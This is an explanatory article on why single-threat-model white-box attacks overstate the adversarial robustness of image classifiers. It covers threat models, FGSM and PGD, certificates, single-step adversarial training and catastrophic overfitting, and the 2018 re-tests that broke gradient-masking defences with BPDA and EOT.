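# Why white-box attacks under one threat model overstate the adversarial robustness of image classifiers

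## What a robustness score measures and which attacker it assumes

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make the classifier return a wrong label, often with a change too small for a person to notice. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) gives the example of VGG-19, an object-recognition network that can correctly label a photograph "tiger cat" but label it "bus" after a slight, specific change to the pixel values.

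Adversarial inputs are older than deep learning. NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, traces them back to 1988 and to attacks on spam filters in 2004. In 2013, Szegedy et al. and Biggio et al. independently found that an attacker can compute these inputs from a model's gradient, which is how fast the model's error rises or falls as each pixel changes.

Researchers usually report robustness as robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still labels correctly after a given attack. Much of the evidence comes from two small datasets, MNIST (grey images of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), one CIFAR-10 network labelled 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly and 45.8% after the strongest attack they ran. The 45.8% depends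 on the network, but also on how well the attack searched and what the test allowed it to change.

### The threat model

Those rules are the threat model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides it into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal may be any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack). Sometimes one direction of error matters much more than the other. For example, the maker of a malware detector worries more about malicious programs that pass as harmless than about harmless programs flagged as malicious.

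The attacker's capabilities are the changes the attacker may make to the input. For images, the altered picture x′ must usually stay within some distance ε of the original x, because a change that small is assumed to leave the true label the same. The perturbation set is the set of all altered pictures that this rule permits.

A defence without a stated threat model can't be tested, because nobody can say which experiment would refute it. The threat model also limits which attacks count as breaking the defence. Carlini and colleagues argue that if a defence is claimed to withstand changes of L2 distance up to 1.5, fooling it with a different kind of change reveals something useful about the model but doesn't break the defence. They concede that the standard distance limits match real threats poorly, but defend them as precise and argue that a model that fails under them will almost certainly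 fail under more realistic conditions too. This argument doesn't show that a model that withstands attacks within the limits is safe in general.

### Four ways to measure a change

Write δ for the list of changes to the pixels, so that x′ = x + δ. Four distances are in common use:

- L0 is the number of pixels altered.
- L1 is the sum of the sizes of all the changes.
- L2 is the Euclidean length of the change, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …).
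- L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel.

The images within a chosen distance ε of the original form a "ball" around it. Some papers scale pixel brightness from 0 to 255 and others from 0 to 1, so the same CIFAR-10 limit may be written as ε = 8 or ε = 8/255 (about 0.03).

These balls have very different shapes, and the difference is easy to compute for MNIST. Each image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the usual limit is an L∞ distance of 0.3. An attacker may shift all 784 pixels by 0.3 each, which gives an L2 distance of √(784 × 0.3²) = 28 × 0.3 = 8.4. That is close to the median L2 distance between a digit and the most similar image with a different label, which Carlini and colleagues put at just under 9.

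Turning one black pixel white and leaving the other 783 alone changes the image by an L2 distance of only 1. The L∞ distance is also 1, more than three times the limit of 0.3, so the new image lies outside the ball. A test at L∞ 0.3 therefore excludes this single white dot, even though it includes a grey haze over the whole digit.

Switching to an L2 limit of 1 reverses the position. The dot is now allowed, while a uniform haze may shift each pixel by no more than 1/28, or about 0.036. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, state the general condition. For two distances Lp and Lq with p < q, on images with d pixel values, neither ball contains the other when

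d^(1/p − 1/q) · ε_q > ε_p > ε_q.

With d = 784 and an L∞ limit of 0.3, this holds for every L2 limit between 0.3 and 8.4. The effect also appears in actual attacks. Croce and Hein found that, on normally trained models and at the limits they used, none of the adversarial examples from an L1 attack fell inside the L∞ ball, and none from an L∞ attack fell inside the L1 ball. Rotations and shifts fit the scheme even less well. Moving a digit sideways by one pixel turns black pixels white all along the edge of the stroke, but a human reader would hardly notice.

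### What the attacker knows

The remaining part of the threat model is what the attacker knows about the defended model. White-box attacks use full knowledge of it, black-box attacks use none of its internal details, and gray-box attacks fall in between. The last four rows of the table are all black-box attacks.

| Attack | What the attacker has | How it proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | Architecture, parameters, the defence itself, gradients | Follows the gradient towards higher error |
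| Gray-box | Part of this, such as the architecture without the parameters | Varies with what is known |
| Score-based | The model's confidence in each class, for any image submitted | Often estimates the gradient from differences between scores |
| Decision-based | Only the predicted label for any image submitted | Often starts from a wrongly labelled image and moves towards the original |
| Transfer | A substitute model, often trained on similar data | Runs a white-box attack on the substitute and tries the results on the target |
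| Oblivious | A substitute, and no idea that a defence is present | Attacks an undefended model and hopes the results carry over |

The label "black-box" gives little information about how strong an attack is. In *SoK*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) surveyed 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and sorted them by whether the attacker can query the target, how much each answer reveals, and what data the attacker already has. Some papers had claimed to beat earlier attacks but had tested those attacks under a stricter threat model than their own. When Suya and colleagues gave one older attack the same knowledge as a newer one, the newer attack no longer beat it.

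White-box tests follow Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, under which designers assume that the attacker knows how the system works and keep secret only something small and replaceable, such as a key. NIST accepts that full knowledge is a very strong assumption, but justifies it as a way to test systems against the worst case. The oblivious attacker is the opposite extreme. Carlini and colleagues regard resistance to such an attacker as a bare minimum that gives no reason to expect resistance to any other.

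### FGSM and PGD

Most white-box tests use one of two gradient methods. Both need a loss function L(θ, x, y), which grows as the model's prediction for image x gets further from the correct label y, where θ is the model's parameters. The attacker searches for the allowed image with the highest loss.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y)).

The sign of each entry in the gradient ∇ₓL shows whether brightening that pixel raises or lowers the loss. FGSM uses only these signs and moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. If the loss were linear in the pixels, no image in the L∞ ball would have a higher loss. Neural networks are not linear, so when ε is large, the slope at the original image can poorly predict the loss at the edge of the ball.

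Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and measures the slope afresh at each:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) ).

Here α is the step size, and Π pulls the result back into the perturbation set. For an L∞ limit, this means clipping each pixel to within ε of its original value and to the valid brightness range. (The method is called "descent" although it raises the loss, because it descends on the negative of the loss.) Testers commonly run the attack from several random starting points in the perturbation set. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, explains that they do this because one failed attack is not evidence of robustness.

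Mądry and colleagues also used PGD for adversarial training, in which an attack alters images during training and the model learns from them. The resulting MNIST network scored lower as the attack searched more thoroughly, even though the L∞ limit stayed at 0.3. The network kept 95.6% accuracy against FGSM, 93.2% against one PGD run of 40 steps, 91.8% against one of 100 steps, and 89.3% against 100 steps from each of 20 starting points.

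Mądry and colleagues had a reason to think the figure would not fall much further. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. They acknowledged that there might be isolated points of much higher loss that gradient methods rarely find. The conjecture does not cover attacks that work without gradients.

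### Why the measured score is an upper bound

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, put this dependence on the attack into a definition. Let S(x) be the perturbation set around image x. The true adversarial risk of a model is the worst loss in that set, averaged over images:

R(θ) = average over (x, y) of [ max over x′ in S(x) of loss(x′, y) ].

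Nobody can compute the maximum by trying every allowed image, so a tester runs some attack f, which returns one image f(x) from the set. The measured risk is the loss at that image:

R̂(θ, f) = average over (x, y) of [ loss(f(x), y) ].

Uesato and colleagues call the difference between them the model's obscurity to the attack:

Obscurity(θ, f) = R(θ) − R̂(θ, f).

Obscurity cannot be negative, because the attack returns a member of S(x) and no member has a higher loss than the maximum. The measured risk is therefore at most the true risk on every image, and so also on average. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, robust accuracy equals 1 minus the risk, so the robust accuracy measured with any attack, however strong, is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy for the same test images. In Mądry's MNIST example, the strongest PGD attack found 6.3 percentage points more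 error than FGSM did, so the network's obscurity to FGSM was at least 6.3 points. Its obscurity to PGD cannot be determined from these numbers.

A held-out test set gives an unbiased estimate of ordinary accuracy, and more images make that estimate more precise. More images don't correct a robustness score for the adversarial examples an attack fails to find, and these misses always make the score too high. Running several different attacks and counting an image as correct only if it survives them all helps reduce this error. Carlini and colleagues recommend this per-image count over a list of separate averages because it gives the tightest upper bound on robust accuracy that the attacks together can support.

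An average can also hide very fragile images, even when the attack is effective. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) selected 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, all of which a reference model came close to confusing with another class, and replaced their labels with that model's second choice. They trained a model on the data, including these "canaries", using Mądry's adversarial training, then attacked the model to make it predict the canaries' true labels. At an L∞ limit of 8/255, they succeeded on 91.10% of the canaries whose false label the model had learned. The conventional attack success rate on ordinary, correctly classified images was 36.82%. The canaries were chosen for their fragility, so 91.10% does not estimate how often ordinary images fail.

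### Certificates bound the score from below

A certificate is a mathematical proof that no image in the perturbation set changes the model's label for a given input. Attacks give an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and certificates of correct labels give a lower bound. Suppose an attack fools a model on 30 of 100 images and a verifier certifies another 40 as correct. True robust accuracy then lies between 40% and 70%, because it is unknown whether the model is robust on the remaining 30.

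Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, closed that gap for one MNIST classifier. They wrote the network as a system of linear constraints, with a binary variable for each unit that could be either on or off within the allowed range, and used a solver to check whether any permitted image gives a wrong label the highest score. A solution is an adversarial example, and a proof that none exists is a certificate. At an L∞ limit of 0.1, they found adversarial examples for 4.38% of the test images and certificates for all the rest, so the robust accuracy is exactly 95.62%. Across the robustly trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 models in their study, the method also found adversarial examples that a strong gradient attack had missed within the same limits.

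Exact answers are expensive, though, and the cost rises with the size of the network. Cheaper verifiers reason about a region somewhat larger than the one the network's outputs can really reach, so they may fail to certify an image that is in fact safe. Randomised smoothing scales better. It classifies many copies of an image with random Gaussian noise added and takes the most frequent label. The certified L2 radius is

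r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where σ is the size of the noise, p₁ a lower bound on the share of copies that get the winning label, p₂ an upper bound on the share for the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the radius comes to about 0.32. Because the shares come from sampling, the guarantee holds with high probability rather than with certainty.

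A certificate proves that no perturbation in one set changes the classifier's label, but it does not cover perturbations outside that set. For example, the white dot on the MNIST digit, at L2 distance 1, is outside a certified radius of 0.32. Croce and Hein found that models with proofs for one distance measure had no guarantee for others, and Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, observe that the usual certificates are unlikely to cover rotations and shifts. They also warn that an image an attacker has already altered can receive a certificate, because a certificate proves that the label stays constant near an input, whether or not the label is right.

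### Search failure and scope failure

A high robust accuracy can thus overstate robustness in two ways. In a search failure, the attack misses errors inside the perturbation set, so the reported number is too high even for the threat model being tested. In a scope failure, the errors lie outside the set, as the white dot lies outside the L∞ ball. The number may be accurate for that set, but it is a mistake to read it as a measure of robustness to small changes in general. More steps and restarts can fix a search failure, but a scope failure requires testing with a different perturbation set.

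Black-box attacks can reveal that a white-box attack has missed adversarial examples. An attacker with the full model can do anything an outsider can, including submitting images, reading off scores or labels, and training a substitute model, so the best white-box attack is at least as good as any black-box one. A particular white-box algorithm can still do worse. If PGD fools a model on 20% of images and a decision-based attack fools it on 50% under the same limits, PGD has missed adversarial examples for at least 30% of the images. The cause may be gradient masking, in which a model's gradients mislead attacks even though adversarial examples remain nearby.

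Even on ordinary, undefended networks, attacks that see only the model's predicted labels can come close to gradient attacks. The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues starts from an image that the model already gets wrong, tries small random moves that bring it closer to the original, and keeps a move only if the label stays wrong. On CIFAR-10 its median squared change per pixel was 5.6 × 10⁻⁶, slightly smaller than the 5.8 × 10⁻⁶ of DeepFool, the best of the three gradient attacks in the comparison. On MNIST the strongest gradient attack was clearly better, at 0.0022 against 0.0036 for the Boundary Attack.

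As expected, Mądry's networks were less accurate against white-box attacks than against black-box ones. The CIFAR-10 model kept 64.2% accuracy against the best transfer attack and 45.8% against white-box PGD. Uesato and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network by the same method and attacked it with SPSA, a score-based attack that estimates slopes from pairs of small random changes to the image. The network kept 51% accuracy against SPSA and 47% against PGD, and SPSA succeeded on only 0.2% of images where PGD had failed. They rightly called this far from conclusive, since two attacks can miss the same error, but it is evidence that PGD searched that network well. This evidence applies only to the L∞ ball in which both attacks ran.

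Scope needs a measure of its own. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, compare two ways to score a model against several perturbation sets S₁, …, Sₙ. One averages the error rates for the separate sets. The other takes the error rate against an attacker who picks, for each image, whichever set does the most harm:

R_union = R(θ; S₁ ∪ … ∪ Sₙ).

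Union accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly under every perturbation type tested, and union error is the remaining share. Union error is never lower than the average error across those types. Tramèr and Boneh consider it the more natural measure for security, since a real attacker has no reason to use only one type.

In a hypothetical test on ten images, an L∞ attack leaves 7 correctly classified and an L2 attack leaves 6. Four images survive both attacks, three survive only the L∞ attack, two survive only the L2 attack, and one survives neither. The average accuracy is 65%, but the union accuracy is 40%. Separate scores of 70% and 60% are consistent with any union accuracy from 30%, if as few images as possible survive both attacks, to 60%, if every image that survives the L2 attack also survives the L∞ attack. To find the union accuracy, a tester has to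 run both attacks on the same images and record the result for each one.

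## Single-step adversarial training: models that resisted only their own gradients

Adversarial training takes longer when the attack it uses has more gradient steps. On CIFAR-10, Vivek and Babu (2020), in *Single-step Adversarial training with Dropout Scheduling*, measured about 820 seconds per pass through the training data with multi-step PGD and about 159 with single-step FGSM. The shorter training time made FGSM attractive for large datasets. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, applied single-step training to ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and found that it made a network robust to single-step attacks. Multi-step attacks still broke the network, but they transferred poorly between models, so Kurakin and colleagues expected the network to withstand attackers who could not see inside it.

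Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, showed that this expectation was wrong. They attacked the same adversarially trained network, an Inception v3, with Step-LL, a variant of FGSM that steps towards the class the model considers least likely. At an L∞ limit of 16/256, the white-box attack produced an error rate of 26.6%, compared with 22.0% on unaltered images. Examples made on a different, undefended network produced an error rate of 36.3%. An attacker without the model's parameters thus did better than one who had them, because the white-box attack failed to find effective adversarial examples that existed.

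### The degenerate minimum

Single-step training looks for parameters θ that make the average of L(θ, x_FGSM, y) small, where x_FGSM is the image that FGSM produces from the current model. Two very different models can achieve this. In one, no allowed image has a high loss, so the model is robust. In the other,

L(θ, x_FGSM, y) ≪ max over x′ in S(x) of L(θ, x′, y).

In the second solution, high-loss images exist near x, but the FGSM step doesn't reach them. Tramèr and colleagues call this a degenerate minimum. In Uesato's terms, the model has a large obscurity to FGSM. Training can reach this solution because the same parameters determine both the model's answer and the direction of the attack.

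A one-dimensional example shows how a gradient can mislead. Suppose an attacker may change one pixel by δ, with |δ| ≤ 0.3, and the loss changes by

L(δ) = δ − 0.1·sin(20δ).

The loss rises overall with δ, but a small ripple reverses its slope near the original image. The slope is 1 − 2·cos(20δ), which equals −1 at δ = 0. FGSM therefore moves the full distance to δ = −0.3, where the loss is about −0.33, lower than at the start. The maximum, about 0.35, is near δ = +0.26. Around the origin, the slope has the wrong sign only for δ between about −0.05 and 0.05. At δ = 0.1 it has the correct sign, at about +1.8.

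Taking more steps from the same starting point doesn't help here. Small gradient steps from δ = 0 stop at a local peak of about 0.03 near δ = −0.05, while steps from δ = 0.1 reach the true maximum.

Tramèr and colleagues found the same kind of curvature when they plotted the loss of the trained Inception v3 around individual images. On 1,000 test images, Step-LL reached 19% of the loss that an iterative attack reached against an ordinary Inception v3, and 7% against the adversarially trained one. The trained network's gradients had not vanished. Their average length was 0.17, compared with 0.10 in the ordinary network, but they pointed in directions that didn't help the attack.

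Adversarial training made the network's single-step perturbations weaker; the network hadn't just memorised what such examples look like. Memorisation alone would have left its examples as likely as usual to fool other networks, but an undefended Inception v4 made errors on only 31.1% of the examples from the adversarially trained Inception v3, compared with 39.2% of those from the ordinary version.

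This account fits "label leaking", an effect Kurakin and colleagues had noticed earlier, in which a model scores higher on adversarial images than on unaltered ones. They attributed it to constructing the attack with the true label, which leaves regularities that a model can exploit. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports the effect even for attacks built without true labels, and suggests that the FGSM direction can lower the loss, as it does in the example above. In an extreme case, a network that Vivek and Babu later trained with FGSM on CIFAR-10 correctly labelled 94.04% of unaltered images, 98.54% of images altered by FGSM and 0.09% of images altered by a seven-step PGD attack.

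### A random step before the gradient

If the gradient misleads only very close to the image, an attacker can move away before measuring it. Tramèr and colleagues proposed R+FGSM, which spends part α of the limit ε on a random step and the rest on a gradient step:

x′ = x + α · sign(random Gaussian noise),

x_adv = x′ + (ε − α) · sign(∇ₓ′ L(θ, x′, y)).

The attack still computes only one gradient. With α = 0.1 in the one-dimensional example, the random step gives δ = 0.1 or δ = −0.1, and the slope is positive at both. The remaining step of 0.2 then raises δ to 0.3, with a loss of about 0.33, or to 0.1, with a loss of about 0.01, both higher than FGSM's −0.33.

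The table gives error rates for networks trained on single-step adversarial examples. On ImageNet, the attacks are Step-LL and its random-start version, with a perturbation limit of 16/256. On MNIST, they are FGSM and R+FGSM, with a limit of 0.3. The last column gives the highest error from single-step examples made on another model. The MNIST figures come from the appendix of the paper by Tramèr and colleagues, who label the network designs A to D.

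| Adversarially trained network | White-box, one step | White-box, random start | Transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 (ImageNet) | 26.6% | 64.8% | 36.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2 (ImageNet) | 21.4% | 37.5% | 31.0% |
| A (MNIST) | 2.2% | 14.8% | 10.7% |
| B, with input dropout (MNIST) | 11.6% | 11.1% | 8.9% |
| B, without input dropout (MNIST) | 4.3% | 40.6% | 17.9% |
| C (MNIST) | 3.7% | 17.1% | 29.3% |
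| D, fully connected (MNIST) | 25.5% | 47.5% | 32.1% |

In six of the seven rows, both alternatives beat the ordinary white-box step. For the adversarially trained Inception v3, the random-start attack also beat an attack with two gradient steps, which reached 58.3% error. A random first step therefore strengthened the attack more than a first gradient step did. Part of the gain is unrelated to the defence, because a random start also raised the error of an ordinary Inception v3 from 69.6% to 80.0%.

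Network B is the exception. It contains input dropout, which blanks out a random fraction of the pixels during training. Tramèr and colleagues think that this varies the training examples enough to prevent the degenerate solution. When they removed the dropout layer, the gap reappeared. Input dropout helped networks A, C and D only marginally.

R+FGSM is a useful diagnostic, but high accuracy against it is weak evidence of robustness. Tramèr and colleagues also trained an MNIST network on R+FGSM examples, and it reached over 90% accuracy against R+FGSM but 18.0% against 20-step PGD.

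### Ensemble adversarial training

To keep a model from shaping all of its own training attacks, Tramèr and colleagues used ensemble adversarial training, in which each batch contains adversarial images made either on the current model or on one of several fixed, previously trained networks. The model can't weaken the examples that come from the fixed networks. For Inception v3, they used up to three such networks, then tested the trained model with various single-step and multi-step attacks transferred from other networks not used in training.

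Ensemble adversarial training lowered the highest error from any transfer attack to 33.4%, from 40.8% with ordinary single-step training, but raised the white-box Step-LL error from 26.6% to 43.3%. A tester who looked only at the white-box single-step score would have preferred the model that was weaker against transfer attacks. An Inception ResNet v2 trained with the ensemble method had a highest transfer error of 27.0% and finished first among 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition in which attackers had no access to the defended models.

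Ensemble training gave almost no protection against multi-step white-box attacks. Tramèr and colleagues acknowledged that their network's error rates under these attacks were similar to those of the earlier network. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) measured 1.3% accuracy for an ensemble-trained network under their strongest white-box attack, compared with 0.7% for a network with no adversarial training.

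The transfer results were also too high. Adversarial examples that Kannan and colleagues made on a network trained with multi-step attacks cut the accuracy of the ensemble-trained Inception v3 from 66.6% to 47.1%. In a note added in April 2020, Tramèr and colleagues report that a newer transfer attack reduced their best ImageNet model's accuracy to 22%, compared with 73.0% in their original tests.

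### Testing with examples from earlier checkpoints

*Gray-box Adversarial Training* (Vivek, Mopuri and Babu, 2018) criticized the usual test, in which researchers generated adversarial images from the final model and measured its accuracy on them. If training has weakened the final model's gradients, this test uses the weakest available attacker. The paper proposed saving the model after every pass through the data, generating FGSM examples from each saved version, and testing the final model on all of them. Vivek and colleagues showed the accuracies in a "robustness plot" and took the lowest accuracy at each ε as the worst-case performance, A_w.

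The saved versions may come from the same network and training method as the target, or from a different network or method. Vivek and colleagues call attacks using either kind "gray-box". In their plots for FGSM-trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes), accuracy was high on examples from late versions and dropped sharply on examples from early ones.

They then used early versions for defence. Their gray-box adversarial training saves a copy of the model each time the training loss has fallen by 0.2, and mixes examples from these copies into later batches. It needs no separately trained networks. These are the worst-case accuracies, with the best of three variants shown for ensemble training:

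| Training method | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | CIFAR-100, 8/255 | CIFAR-100, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.2% | 9.34% | 7.09% | 4.8% |
| FGSM | 56.09% | 22.87% | 44.04% | 18.58% |
| Ensemble | 56.11% | 34.84% | 37.43% | 15.98% |
| Gray-box | 79.28% | 60.81% | 65.43% | 67.41% |

The proposed test does find errors that the usual one missed, but the figures for the proposed defence are more doubtful. On CIFAR-100, the defence's accuracy rises from 65.43% to 67.41% when the perturbation limit doubles from 8/255 to 16/255. True robust accuracy can't rise with the limit, because every image allowed at 8/255 is also allowed at 16/255. The larger steps must have missed errors that the smaller ones found. The attacks used to compute A_w all take a single step, so the table gives no evidence about PGD.

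Two of the same researchers supplied that evidence for plain FGSM training in 2020, and their results also show that a black-box transfer test can rank a network with almost no robustness above a more robust one. Their FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 network had 0.09% accuracy against white-box PGD but 86.90% against FGSM examples transferred from an undefended DenseNet. A PGD-trained network had 47.23% accuracy against white-box PGD and 80.29% against the same kind of transfer.

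### Catastrophic overfitting

*Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) gave this failure its current name, "catastrophic overfitting". During single-step training, accuracy against PGD suddenly drops to 0%, even on the training images. The paper also showed that single-step training with a random start, a well-chosen step size and early stopping can avoid the collapse and give white-box robustness comparable to that of PGD training. Tramèr and colleagues called this result surprising in their 2020 note because their own R+FGSM training had failed.

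In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), Andriushchenko and Flammarion linked the collapse to a sharp drop in local linearity, the bending that misleads FGSM in the one-dimensional example. They reproduced the collapse in a network with a single convolutional layer. Setting one of that layer's filters to zero raised the agreement between gradients at nearby points from 0.08 to 0.71, its level before the collapse.

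Two more recent papers describe the collapse differently. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that the network almost completely loses the features that several classes share. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, liken the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes a model give a particular answer. They argue that the training perturbations become weak triggers that distinguish the classes. If so, this would also help explain label leaking. These accounts may well be compatible, since they describe different parts of the same network.

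In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) trained a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at 8/255. In one epoch (a full pass through the training data), accuracy against ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5%, while the network continued to resist FGSM. Most of the fall happened between two consecutive checkpoints, saved 100 batches apart. Over that interval, accuracy against PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the FGSM and PGD directions dropped from 0.82 to 0.00, so the training attack no longer approximated PGD.

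Robust accuracy rose to 86% when measured with three PGD steps of 2/255, even though the same network's accuracy collapsed under ten steps. Three such steps can't cover the full distance of 8/255, but the rise shows that gradient masking can make an iterative white-box attack overstate robustness, as it does with FGSM.

Pan attributes the collapse to the weights drifting in a direction that hardly affects the training loss. Along a straight line from a running average of the weights to the collapsed weights, the loss changed by at most 7.5%, while robustness fell by 69–77%. Minimizing the loss therefore does almost nothing to reverse the drift. Pan's remedy resets the weights to their running average whenever validation accuracy against PGD falls more than eight points below its best. Pan added the reset to a stronger single-step method that had collapsed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs, and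 none of the four runs with the reset collapsed. Pan calculates that with so few runs, the collapse rate could still be as high as 53%. The reset does not work for plain FGSM training, because the running average drifts too.

Some single-step training avoids this failure. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) found FGSM surprisingly stable for fine-tuning models pretrained on other data. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, compared over twenty fast methods under identical conditions, with three runs each. Their strongest test was AutoAttack, a fixed combination of several attacks. Under it, the best single-step method kept 50.10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 50.49% for the best PGD-trained model, and took less than half as long to train.

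Other methods in the benchmark were unreliable. ELLE, which is designed to keep the loss surface locally linear, averaged 32.46% under AutoAttack with a standard deviation of 25.27 points. Two runs near 47% and one near 3% would produce those figures. The same three runs averaged 47.19% against 50-step PGD, so even a long gradient attack missed many of the errors that AutoAttack found. While developing the reset, Pan also found a collapsed network that kept a high validation score against ten-step PGD after losing its robustness on the test images.

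## The 2018 re-tests of published defences

Training with FGSM unintentionally produced networks that mislead gradient attacks. Several other defences from 2017 and early 2018 disrupt the gradient by putting a rounding step, a random draw or a very long computation between the image and the label. In February 2018, two groups independently re-tested some of these defences with stronger attacks.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined the defences accepted for ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, and selected the nine that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. They attacked each one within the distance limit its designers had used, because success at a larger limit would not show that the original test was wrong. Seven of the nine relied on gradient masking. The new attacks defeated six of these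 completely and one partly.

Uesato and colleagues audited five defences, including the two highest-scoring entries in a 2017 contest. The other audit also covered four of these: random resizing, PixelDefend, Mądry's adversarial training, and image transformations such as JPEG compression. The fifth is the contest winner, a denoising network.

### Three causes of masking

Athalye and colleagues sort the masked defences by what goes wrong with the gradient. "Shattered" gradients are missing or incorrect, usually because the defence contains an operation that has no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A slight change in brightness usually alters none of the digits, so the derivative is zero except at the points where a digit flips, where it doesn't exist.

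In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) proposed changing each image before classification, for example by compressing it as a JPEG, reducing the number of brightness levels, or rebuilding it from small patches of unaltered photographs. They wrote that their best defences were strong because they were non-differentiable and random.

The second cause is randomness, which produces what Athalye and colleagues call "stochastic" gradients. If the defended model changes randomly with every query, the gradient from one query may be a poor guide to the next. *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense* (Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) switches off a random subset of a network's internal signals, choosing weaker ones more often, and scales up the rest. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie,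 Zhang and colleagues, 2017) randomises the picture and leaves the network unchanged. It enlarges the picture from 299 pixels a side to a random size of up to 330, then places it at a random position in a 331-pixel frame. A picture of side r fits into the frame in (331 − r + 1)² positions, so there are 12,528 possible combinations of size and position.

The third cause, "vanishing or exploding" gradients, comes from very long computations. By the chain rule, the gradient through many steps is a product of many factors. A hundred factors of 0.9 multiply to about 0.00003, and a hundred factors of 1.1 to about 14,000. In *PixelDefend* (2017), Song, Nowozin and colleagues proposed to "purify" each image before classifying it. Their method uses a PixelCNN, a model that estimates how probable each pixel value is given the pixels before it. It changes each value in turn, within a fixed limit, to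 the level that the PixelCNN rates most probable. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so the computation has 3,072 successive stages.

Song and colleagues tried to attack the whole system, but the gradients vanished and the "adversarial" images came out identical to the originals. They gave two more reasons to think that adversarial examples are hard to find. Gradient methods also failed to raise an image's probability under the PixelCNN, and the PixelCNN and the classifier had been trained separately, so a change that fools one is unlikely to fool the other. They published their code and invited attacks. Adversarial examples could still be common, because the vanishing gradients and the failure to raise the probability show only that gradient methods have difficulty finding them.

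### Repairing the gradient

Each cause has a matching repair. For shattered gradients, Athalye and colleagues introduced Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). Let g be the operation that changes the image and f the classifier behind it, so the defended model computes f(g(x)). A defence of this kind has to leave ordinary images recognisable, so g(x) is close to x, and the attacker can treat the slope of g as 1:

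∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇ᵤ f(u), evaluated at u = g(x).

The attack runs the real defence on the forward pass to get the model's output for the current image, and leaves g out only when it computes the gradient on the backward pass.

An example with one pixel shows why this works. Suppose g rounds brightness to the nearest 0.1, the loss grows with the rounded value, and the pixel starts at 0.40. The true derivative is zero, so PGD never moves the pixel. If BPDA treats the slope as 1 and takes steps of 0.02, the pixel goes to 0.42, 0.44 and then 0.46, where the rounded value jumps to 0.5. The first two steps don't change the output, which is why BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary gradient attack.

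If g is not close to the identity, the attacker substitutes another smooth function that resembles g. For thermometer encoding, Athalye and colleagues replaced each digit's sudden jump with a ramp. The attacker must use the substitute only in the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues also used it in the forward pass, the attack failed completely against PixelDefend and became many times weaker against thermometer encoding.

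The repair for random defences is to attack the average. If t is a random transformation, the attacker raises the expected loss, and the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients:

∇ₓ E[L(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ L(t(x))] ≈ (1/k) · Σ ∇ₓ L(tᵢ(x)).

In Expectation over Transformation (EOT), the attacker draws k transformations, computes the gradient for each and averages the gradients. Against Dhillon's random pruning, k = 10 was enough.

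EOT also counters an argument that Xie and colleagues had made for their defence, because an attacker doesn't have to go through every pattern. They thought the strongest attack would take all 12,528 patterns into account, which they called "computationally impossible", so their own strongest test used a small fixed set. EOT draws fresh random patterns at each step. These samples estimate the average slope well enough, and they keep the attack from tailoring its changes to a few patterns that the defence may never draw.

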